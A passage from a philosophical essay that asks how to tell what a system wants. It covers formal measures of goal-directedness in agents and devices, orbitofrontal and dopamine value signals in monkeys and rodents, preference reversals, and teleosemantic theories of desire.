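| Thermostat | Restores the warmth after someone opens a window | Starts from any low temperature, but always by using the furnace |
| Foraging animal | Resumes its search after an interruption | Walks, digs, climbs or waits, depending on where the food is |

A marble in a bowl does nearly as well on counterfactual tests as a thermostat. To exclude the marble, Nagel added that the disturbance and the correction must be independent of each other. The marble fails this condition because its height on the side of the bowl, together with gravity, determines the force that brings it back. The thermostat meets it because no law of nature connects an open window with a burning furnace, and whoever connected them could disconnect them again.

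These criteria still don't determine which of a system's results is its goal. Whenever the thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, it also brings its metal strip back to a certain curvature. We can separate the two results by putting a lamp beside the thermostat that keeps the strip 5 degrees warmer than the room. The room then settles at about 15 degrees, while the strip stays within its usual range of curvature. One could conclude that the thermostat's goal was always the curvature, or that its goal is a room at 20 degrees and the lamp causes an error. But we can call this an error only if we have already decided that the goal is the room's temperature.

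### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less reliably. An interpreter works out how probable the observed actions are on average under each kind of description. If she starts by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

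P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability of the actions under the agent hypotheses and D is their average probability under the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that determined each move from the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons and took the best available step with some fixed probability. The researchers averaged over all possible values of that probability.

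The triangle's moves were hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device hypotheses when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and over 900 times more probable under the agent hypotheses when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because the simple rules of the device hypotheses predicted this long route even less well than the agent hypotheses did.

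The verdict can depend on which kinds of agent the interpreter considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Given these moves, it was almost certainly an agent if agents could change goals, but almost certainly a device if each agent had to keep a single goal.

Orseau and colleagues also considered a more general version that gives lower probability to programs that are long or slow. They noticed that almost everything might then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the planning that agent hypotheses rely on. To compensate, they suggested doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large that correction should be. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

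The marble resembles a falling stone, which they classify as a device because Newton's laws predict its path more simply than any goal does. They consider the thermostat borderline because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The foraging animal would probably count as an agent if its food is among the goals on the list.

### Changing what actions do

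In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so stop the water as well as if it were trying to. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

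In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If someone changed the ice so that the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time, these chances would swap, and a mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the change would choose left.

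An experimenter who wants to find the mouse's goal can proceed as follows:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each, identify the rule that governs it, such as how slippery the ice is.
2. Change one rule at a time, over enough trials for the mouse to learn about the change, and see whether it starts choosing differently.
3. Arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it now ignores changes to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means.
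4. Arrange things so that its choices no longer affect its position. If it now ignores changes to the cheese as well, it had been adapting because of what its choices led to.

If the mouse responds in all these ways, the procedure identifies the direction as its decision and getting the cheese as what it cares about for its own sake.

The marble fails this test because it rolls down the slope beneath it wherever the slope leads. If someone dug a deeper hollow behind a ridge, the marble wouldn't climb the ridge to reach it. The thermostat fails too. If someone rewired the furnace to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But Kenton and colleagues note that designers who knew about such a furnace would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. A foraging animal passes the test on its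 own if it can learn that its food has moved.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but the proof depends on several assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available to them. So the theorem shows how to find the goals of rational agents, but not that the systems we test are rational. Another assumption rules out agents that share a goal. If a robot is helping a person get what she wants, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

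Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed rewards also applies to counterfactual tests, because describing how a system would act in altered worlds only describes more of its policy. A mouse that hates cheese but always picks the option it expects to like least would adapt to every change just as a mouse that loves cheese and chooses competently would.

### Scoring a candidate goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for the rules, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only if the description includes them. The paper's own measure, which doesn't need those variables, is how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is pursuing a given goal.

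To make predictions from a goal, we need to know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that it could achieve. At each level, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume as little else as possible. For a single decision, the score for a utility function u is then

G(u) = max over β of E[ln p_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)],

with

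p_β(a | s) = exp(β u(a, s)) / Σ exp(β u(a′, s)).

Here n is the number of options, u(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all options a′. E is an average over what the system actually does. β represents competence. The predicted system nearly always picks the best option when β is large and positive, picks at random when β is 0, and tends to pick worse options when β is negative.

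Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The value of β that predicts best is ln 2, about 0.69, which gives going towards the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

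Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, but neither does reversing it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This would separate mice that approach cheese from mice that avoid it, but only by ruling out the possibility that a mouse wants cheese and systematically fails to get it.

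The measure also doesn't distinguish animals from simpler things. If we count rolling left and rolling right as a marble's two options, the marble always takes the one that leads to the bottom, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the bottom. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets the same score. Both score higher than the mouse that makes mistakes, at least on a single choice.

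When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. One of their experiments suggests that this function needn't be the goal that produced the behaviour. They found the best policy for getting a program across a windy grid to any of several goal squares, then scored it. With the largest goal region, the policy scored 18.9 for the utility function used to produce it, but the search reached an average of 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better.

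### What the interpreter supplies

Each of these tests gives a definite result only after someone has specified several things:

- For Orseau and colleagues, the system's inputs and outputs, the possible device rules and goals with a prior probability for each, a model of the environment, and an account of how agents make mistakes.
- For Kenton and colleagues, a list of variables, a division between the variables and the rules that govern them, and a way to change each rule so that the system can learn about it.
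- For MacDermott and colleagues, the decisions and the options at each, a candidate utility function or the variables it may depend on, and enough access to the environment to see what other policies would achieve.

The choice of variables, like the choice of boundaries, can change the answer. If Kenton and colleagues' list of variables leaves out the cheese, their test identifies the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the maximum score to every system that never acts at random if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, because such a system could have the goal of doing exactly what it does.

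### The argument that no measure is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. According to the paper, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that are out of reach. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score. A score of 0 therefore shows that every way of behaving is equally directed at the cheese, and the mouse may still want some. A stone that can't move would also score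 0, even in a grid with cheese.

I think these cases show that some situations provide little evidence about goals, not that there is no fact to discover. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. We can test the mouse by putting cheese in its grid. The stone can't move in either grid, so its behaviour gives no evidence of a goal in any situation. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do and then how fully it uses those capabilities for a task.

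Specifying the goal is a harder problem. If a mouse goes to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. We could always make the goal more specific by adding another condition. A tennis player, for example, may want to win, or to win within an hour.

Counterfactual tests can settle many questions about what a mouse wants. If we swap its cheese for another piece and the mouse eats it just as eagerly, it didn't want only the first piece. If it ignores cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow, it probably wasn't planning to store any. But no finite series of tests can rule out every further condition on the mouse's goal, and some goals differ only in ways that the mouse can't detect. The mouse will eat a perfect imitation with the smell, taste and nutrients of cheese whether it wants cheese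 or anything that smells and tastes like cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly describe a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. To say that cheese is its real goal, we have to look beyond its behaviour, perhaps to what made it start seeking yellow things.

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a score can be objective even if it is relative to a candidate goal. Once we specify the mouse's options, its environment and a utility function, anyone who does the calculation correctly gets 0.19. The score describes how well a model fits a system, but how well a model predicts is an objective matter, as Dennett argued for the intentional stance. It can be a fact about the mouse that the cheese's position predicts its movements much better than the lamp's position does.

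But this reply doesn't tell us which candidate to choose. The mouse gets the same score for wanting the cheese as for wanting to avoid it, and it may get a higher score for a narrower goal. Choosing the candidate with the highest score doesn't help if the candidates include the goal of doing whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Both are reasonable ways to make useful predictions, but neither follows from the facts about the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this much, since they allow that such measures may be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear.

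MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better by working out the algorithm inside a system and seeing which variables it is directed towards. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this idea. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that systems don't encode their goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. This conclusion seems too strong because the small networks only sorted data points into categories and arguably had no goals to find. A classifier given only raw weights may also miss structure that a researcher could find by tracing how the network works.

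## Whether brains contain utilities

Realists think a preference is an inner state that helps cause choices, so they expect that tracing how a system works could reveal what it prefers.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave a reason for looking at mechanisms. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour without thinking. Programmers first list every hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour, but if the judge chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the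 programmers would have to prepare for 10⁶⁰ conversations.

Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves onto the other's board. He also argued that the same method could in principle control a robot that behaves like a person in every situation.

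Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to desire. If the judge offers tea or coffee, the machine prints Aunt Bertha's request for tea. If the judge had said that the tea was stale, the machine would have responded as she would, because the programmers prepared a reply for that too. The machine therefore passes any counterfactual test the judge can devise, although nothing in it compares tea with coffee.

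No one could build such a machine, so in practice behaviour may still be good evidence of a mechanism that compares outcomes. Block also imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose minds work quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. A lookup table seems to be the wrong mechanism for having preferences, but many others might be suitable.

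### Monkeys choosing between juices

Neuroscientists have searched for preferences mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area of the brain just above the eyes. For *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) describes a typical trial of this kind. The monkey looks at the centre of a screen while coloured squares appear on either side. The colour indicates the juice, and the number of squares indicates the amount. After a second or two, the monkey looks towards one of the offers and receives that juice.

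A monkey's choices between juices give an exchange rate between them. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey that is indifferent between one unit of grape juice and three units of apple juice values grape juice three times as much as apple juice. The table uses this rate to give the value of several offers in units of apple juice.

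| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the grape juice | Value of the apple juice | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 grape, 1 apple | Grape | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 grape, 1 apple | Grape | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 grape, 1 apple | Grape | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 grape, 2 apple | Grape | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 grape, 4 apple | Apple | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 grape, 6 apple | Apple | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons that matched each kind of entry. Offer value cells followed the value of one of the juices, regardless of which juice the monkey chose. Chosen value cells followed the last column, so their firing fell and then rose again down the list of offers. In one of these cells, chosen value accounted for 86% of the variation in firing. A third group fired differently depending on which juice the monkey chose. The responses didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice was on or which way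 the monkey moved its eyes.

The responses of chosen value cells are hard to explain by the physical properties of the juices. Two units of grape and six of apple differ in taste and volume, but a chosen value cell responds about equally to them because they are worth the same to this monkey. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, estimated the exchange rate from the firing of such cells and found no statistically significant difference from the rate they inferred from choices. But a chosen value exists only once the monkey has chosen, so these cells can't supply the information it decides on, though the offer value cells might.

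### Changing the signal

If offer value cells help to cause choices, changing their firing should change what the monkey chooses. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* by passing small electric currents into the orbitofrontal cortex. Shi explained in an interview for Washington University in St. Louis that this is difficult because grape cells and apple cells are mixed together there, so a current excites both. In many other parts of the cortex, neighbouring neurons represent the same thing, so a current affects them all in the same direction.

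The researchers got round this by using the way offer value cells adapt. A cell responds less steeply when the values on offer cover a wider range, as *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes. Suppose each extra unit of juice adds 10 spikes a second when offers go up to 3 units, but only 5 when they go up to 6. A current that adds 5 spikes a second then has the same effect as half a unit of juice in the first case and a whole unit in the second. So a current that excites the cells for both juices equally should make the monkey favour the juice whose value varies more. Weak currents biased choices in this way, while stronger currents made them more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that weak stimulation could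 also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either.

These results are good evidence that the signals affect monkeys' choices. Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have had less consistent results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner et al., 2018) found that rats chose normally without the middle part of the area, as they had without the outer part in an earlier experiment. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang et al., 2020) found that the exchange rate between juices changed erratically when the outer part was switched off in mice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore et al., 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a deeper structure, to make such choices.

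These experiments used different species and tasks, and several other brain regions also carry value signals, so an animal may sometimes manage without one of these regions. The signals may also have another use. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They describe a view on which it represents the structure of a task or environment, and value is only one of the things this helps an animal predict. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories about the area, describes models in which the kinds of cell that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found are enough to produce value-based choices. These models show that a brain could choose this way, but not that it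 always does.

### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains routinely compute economic value. By "value" they mean a number that measures an option's worth on a single scale for everything from food to leisure, and that doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that people can compute such numbers when they need to. But a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. Economists who treat utility as a summary of choices don't need the brain to compute it. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had done the geometry.

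There are several ways to choose without a common scale. One is the priority heuristic, which compares gambles one feature at a time. For gambles that involve only gains, it works as follows:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
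3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

This rule predicts the choices that broke the independence axiom in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. In one choice, between 2,400 pounds for certain and a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing, the worst outcomes differ by 2,400 pounds, so the rule selects the certain sum. In the other, between a 34% chance of 2,400 pounds and a 33% chance of 2,500, the worst outcome is nothing in both cases and its probability differs by only one percentage point, so the rule selects the larger prize.

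Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In one model of this kind, a component called the critic estimates how much reward a situation usually brings, and another called the actor stores a tendency towards each action. The tendency towards an action grows when the result is better than the critic's estimate and shrinks when it is worse. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The animal may end up always taking the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These numbers don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

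Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people learned which of two options more often won money and, separately, which of two others less often lost it. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to take the one that lost money, which had been the better option in its own pair. Palminteri and colleagues explained this by saying that people learn values relative to their context. The result therefore counts against values stored on a fixed scale, but not against stored values of every kind.

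Hayden and Niv also question what the neurons represent. In a 1999 experiment, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, as though they registered a comparison. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a cell's response to one juice typically stayed the same when the other juice changed (*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*). Rustichini and colleagues found that adaptation to a new range of offers changed the cells' firing but not the monkeys' preferences, so something later in the circuit must correct for it. A cell's firing may therefore represent value once we account for its recent history, even if the firing rate alone doesn't.

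The cells might also just identify the juices. With only a few juices, some cells would by chance fire most for the best and least for the worst. Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test, in which two cues that each predict 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that predicts 0.2. They knew of no one who had tried it. Cells that only identify particular cues would fail this test, but cells that measure the volume of juice would pass it, so a version that combined different goods would be more informative.

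Hayden and Niv's last objection is harder to test. Experimenters can make people prefer an item just by drawing attention to it, which shouldn't change what it is worth. To tell whether a neuron represents worth or preference, they would need a case where the two differ. But they can measure worth only through preferences, so they can't independently identify such a case. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the brain contains a measure of worth that underlies its owner's preferences, but it matters less to a realist about preferences themselves. If some neurons always changed with the animal's preferences and caused its choices, they would be what that realist was looking for.

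### When two measurements disagree

This assumes that the animal has definite preferences for the neurons to represent. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that two ordinary ways of measuring a person's preference can give opposite answers. They used pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

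The two bets have almost the same average winnings, $3.86 and $3.85. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer.

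In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott responded with experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". One explanation they considered was that people had no reason to answer carefully. In their first experiment, they paid one group a fixed fee and let another play for real money. When people chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time in the fixed-fee group and 70% of the time in the real-money group. When people chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 11% and 13% of the time. According to Collins and James (2015), reversals persisted through all of Grether and Plott's variations, though Cox and Grether later made them less frequent.

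Suppose Ann chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If her prices reflect her preferences, her preferences form a cycle: she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $6, prefers $6 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the safe bet.

We could avoid this conclusion by supposing that Ann has one definite preference and that one of the methods measures it badly. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. This would make prices for long shots too high. The usual method of eliciting prices can also distort them. The seller names her lowest price and then receives a random offer, which she must accept if it is at least that high. Naming her true price is guaranteed to be her best strategy only if she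 obeys axioms such as independence, which many people break.

Random error is a less plausible explanation. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, allowed for some randomness in people's preferences. They found that choices and prices each followed regular patterns, but that the two tasks seemed to involve different ways of thinking. Choosing is not obviously the more accurate method. People may choose the safe bet because its high chance of winning stands out, just as the $16 prize stands out when they set a price.

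Lichtenstein and Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one instead of consulting a ranking they already have. If so, there may be a fact about which bet Ann would choose and a fact about which she would price higher, but no further fact about which she prefers. We could say that she has two preferences, one for each task, or one indeterminate preference. These descriptions hardly differ as long as both deny that she has a ranking independent of the task.

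Recording from Ann's brain might not settle the matter. If her value signals favoured the safe bet while she was choosing and the long shot while she was pricing, they would show the same inconsistency as her choices and prices. But the indeterminacy is limited. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, and if the safe bet paid $40 instead of $4, nearly everyone would presumably both choose it and price it higher. Preference reversals therefore give no reason to doubt preferences between options that differ greatly in value, such as Ann's preference for tea over ditchwater.

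### Dopamine and Schroeder's theory of desire

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are another place to look for preferences. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that these neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light and no longer did so at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

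This pattern resembles a quantity in reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects in the new one, and γ discounts later rewards. If a monkey expects juice worth 1 and nothing afterwards, δ is 0 when the juice comes and −1 when it doesn't. If it expects nothing and gets the juice, δ is 1.

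Later experiments connected these signals with utility and with learning. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) derived monkeys' utility functions for juice from their choices between gambles. The dopamine response to unexpected juice depended on how much utility the juice added, not just on its volume. Rats learn little about a new cue when an older one already predicts their sugar. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Steinberg and colleagues (2013) stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the new cue.

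A prediction error is not itself a preference, since Ann still wants her morning tea when she fully expects it and it produces no error. The reward term, r, matters more, because the error depends on what the brain treats as a reward. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning models presuppose a common scale for r, though not one that meets economists' standards of consistency. If the animal whose tendencies were 0, 0, 1 and 0 had only the first two actions available, it would at first choose between them at random, but it would learn to choose two drops of juice over one. Its preference for more juice shows in how it learns, even though it doesn't show in its stored tendencies.

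The philosopher Timothy Schroeder based a theory of desire on this role. Desires usually lead people to act, make them pleased when they get what they want, and determine what counts as a reward for them. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argued that only the last is essential. To desire tea, on his view, is to represent having tea in a way that makes it a reward, and a reward is whatever contributes positively to a certain kind of learning signal. In people and similar animals, dopamine neurons carry this signal. Someone who is paralysed or too depressed to enjoy tea can therefore still want it.

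The theory suggests a way to settle whether a high score is a reward or a penalty, which the voltage machine's mechanism left open. A rise in a learning signal makes the animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. If we called the signal a penalty, we would have to say that the animal learns to seek penalties. An interpreter could still say this, unless a reward is simply whatever has that effect on learning.

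One objection to Schroeder's theory is that creatures built differently from us could also want things. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, may have no dopamine. Schroeder can reply that his theory is about a kind of learning, which other materials could support. But if Rudolfo's species hatches with all its skills and never learns from reward, the theory implies that he wants nothing, although he makes plans, chooses between them and is disappointed when they fail. It also implies that a woman who lost all reward learning through brain damage would lose her desires at once, even if she still asked for tea and enjoyed it.

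A defender of Schroeder's theory could compare desire with water. People discovered that water is H₂O, and a liquid that only looks like water isn't water. Scientists might likewise discover that desire is the reward system's work, in which case Rudolfo has something that only resembles desire. Block made a similar point about intelligence. But this reply works only if "desire" refers to the mechanism found in humans, and not to its wider role of guiding thought and action. Rudolfo's case supports the wider reading, so Schroeder may have found how desire works in animals like us, but not what all desires have in common. His theory also doesn't explain why Ann's brain state represents having tea, so it needs a separate account of content.

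### What would justify calling a signal "value"

Neuroscientists call a brain signal a "value" signal before they have fully explained what it does. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) points out that economic models assume a single scale of value, which leads researchers to expect value signals in the brain. They calculate values from an animal's choices, look for neurons whose activity tracks those values, and call them value neurons. But attention, arousal and the vigour of movement also tend to increase with value, so the neurons may be tracking one of those instead.

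A swarm of bees choosing a nest site shows why correlation isn't enough to establish that brains contain utilities. According to Hayden and Niv, nest sites vary in about 20 ways that matter to the bees, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and those badly. She then signals her rough impression to the others, and sites gain or lose followers until one wins. The signals correlate with the overall quality of the sites, although no bee has calculated that quality.

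The correlations should therefore hold where other explanations predict something else. A value signal should track an offer's value to the animal even when the offer's volume, position and the movement needed to get it vary separately. The signal for a good should fall when the animal has had its fill of that good but not of others, and the signal should extend to new goods without further training. Brain scans give some support for such a general signal. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports that the same regions respond to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes, and that one of them tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face. But the paper casts doubt on the existence of a common currency, and scans average over many thousands of neurons, and different neurons may respond to different goods.

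Intervening on the signals should also change choices by the amount the scale predicts. Increasing the signal for apple juice, for example, should make the monkey accept a smaller amount of it in place of grape, without changing its ability to tell the juices apart. Ballesta and colleagues' experiments come closest to this, though their currents also reached other kinds of cell.

The name also depends on how the rest of the brain uses the signal. If the same signal determines what the monkey chooses, how hard it will work and what it learns from the result, calling it "value" explains several things at once. If it affects only where the monkey looks, "attention" would be a better name. A cell's own properties don't determine which name fits. *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions* (Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, 2016) reports that when the juices on offer changed, cells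 that had represented one juice came to represent another but kept the same role in the circuit. Some cells fire less as value rises, but they can still be value cells if their low firing leads the cells that receive their output to promote choosing the offer.

If a signal met all these conditions, it would be reasonable to call it "value", and the name would reflect facts about the brain and not just the experimenter's theory. But we would still have to ask whether the signal could be mistaken. Suppose a weak current makes a monkey take apple juice that it would otherwise have refused. If the signal is the monkey's preference, the current briefly changed what the monkey wanted. But if the signal is an estimate of something else, such as how much good the juice will do a thirsty animal, the current made the monkey misjudge the juice without changing its desires. The firing and its effects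 on choice are the same in both cases, so to decide between them we would have to know what the signal is for.

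## Whether evolutionary history or consciousness fixes what a system wants

Biologists usually decide what an organ is for by looking at its past. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive. Teleosemantics applies this idea to the mind, holding that what a state represents depends on why natural selection or learning favoured that state or the mechanism behind it. If this is right, the monkey's history would settle whether the electric current changed its desires or only made it misjudge the juice.

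### Functions and represented goals

Ruth Millikan developed the best-known version of the theory. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, she defines a thing's proper functions as the effects that explain why selection favoured its ancestors or the mechanisms that produce it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it can't. A thing may even fail to perform its function most of the time. The colouring of small animals has the function of hiding them from predators, although predators eat most of them.

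Because functions allow for failure, they exclude the reversed interpretations that behaviour and mechanism left open. The mechanism that sends a mouse to cheese exists because it led earlier mice to food. No mouse left more offspring by trying to avoid food and failing, so avoiding food isn't the mechanism's function. This rules out the interpretation that the mouse hates cheese and always chooses badly, and the interpreter doesn't have to charitably assume that the mouse chooses well.

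Something can have a function without having a desire. A stomach has the function of digesting food, but it isn't about food. According to Millikan, a purpose is about something only if the system represents it. The representation must belong to a set of alternatives that correspond to different outcomes, and its function must be to guide another mechanism to produce its corresponding outcome. If one brain state sends an animal to water, another to salt and a third to shade, then on her account the first state represents getting water as a goal.

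This seems to leave out new desires, such as wanting to visit Paris, which didn't help anyone's ancestors survive. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan compares the mind to a copying machine, whose general function is to reproduce whatever it is given. When it is given a drawing that nobody has copied before, its function is to reproduce that drawing. Similarly, ducklings inherit a mechanism for learning what their mother looks like, so one duckling's memory may have the function of picking out a particular duck, even though no earlier memory had that function. She thinks people inherit general ways of forming concepts and desires, which give each new desire its own function.

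The duckling's case is easy because the general function, learning to recognise its mother, already specifies the target. It is harder to say which general function would make Ann's new desire a desire to visit Paris rather than to enjoy herself abroad.

According to David Papineau, a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports counterexamples from critics. A desire for sunny weather can't help bring about sunshine, and natural selection can't have favoured a desire to commit suicide because of its results. Papineau could reply that concepts get their content from their role in simpler desires and beliefs, and that people combine them in new ways. But this reply needs a detailed account of how concepts combine, which is the problem that Paris raised for Millikan.

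### Learning history

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a larger role to what an animal has learned. He began with bacteria that live in water and can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. Their upward movement looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to detect oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to detect magnetic north. Dretske thought that nothing in the bacteria's history decides between these descriptions. He suggested that a creature represents something definite only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list of signals would then cover every way it could detect that thing, so it would be less plausible that it represents the signals rather than the thing.

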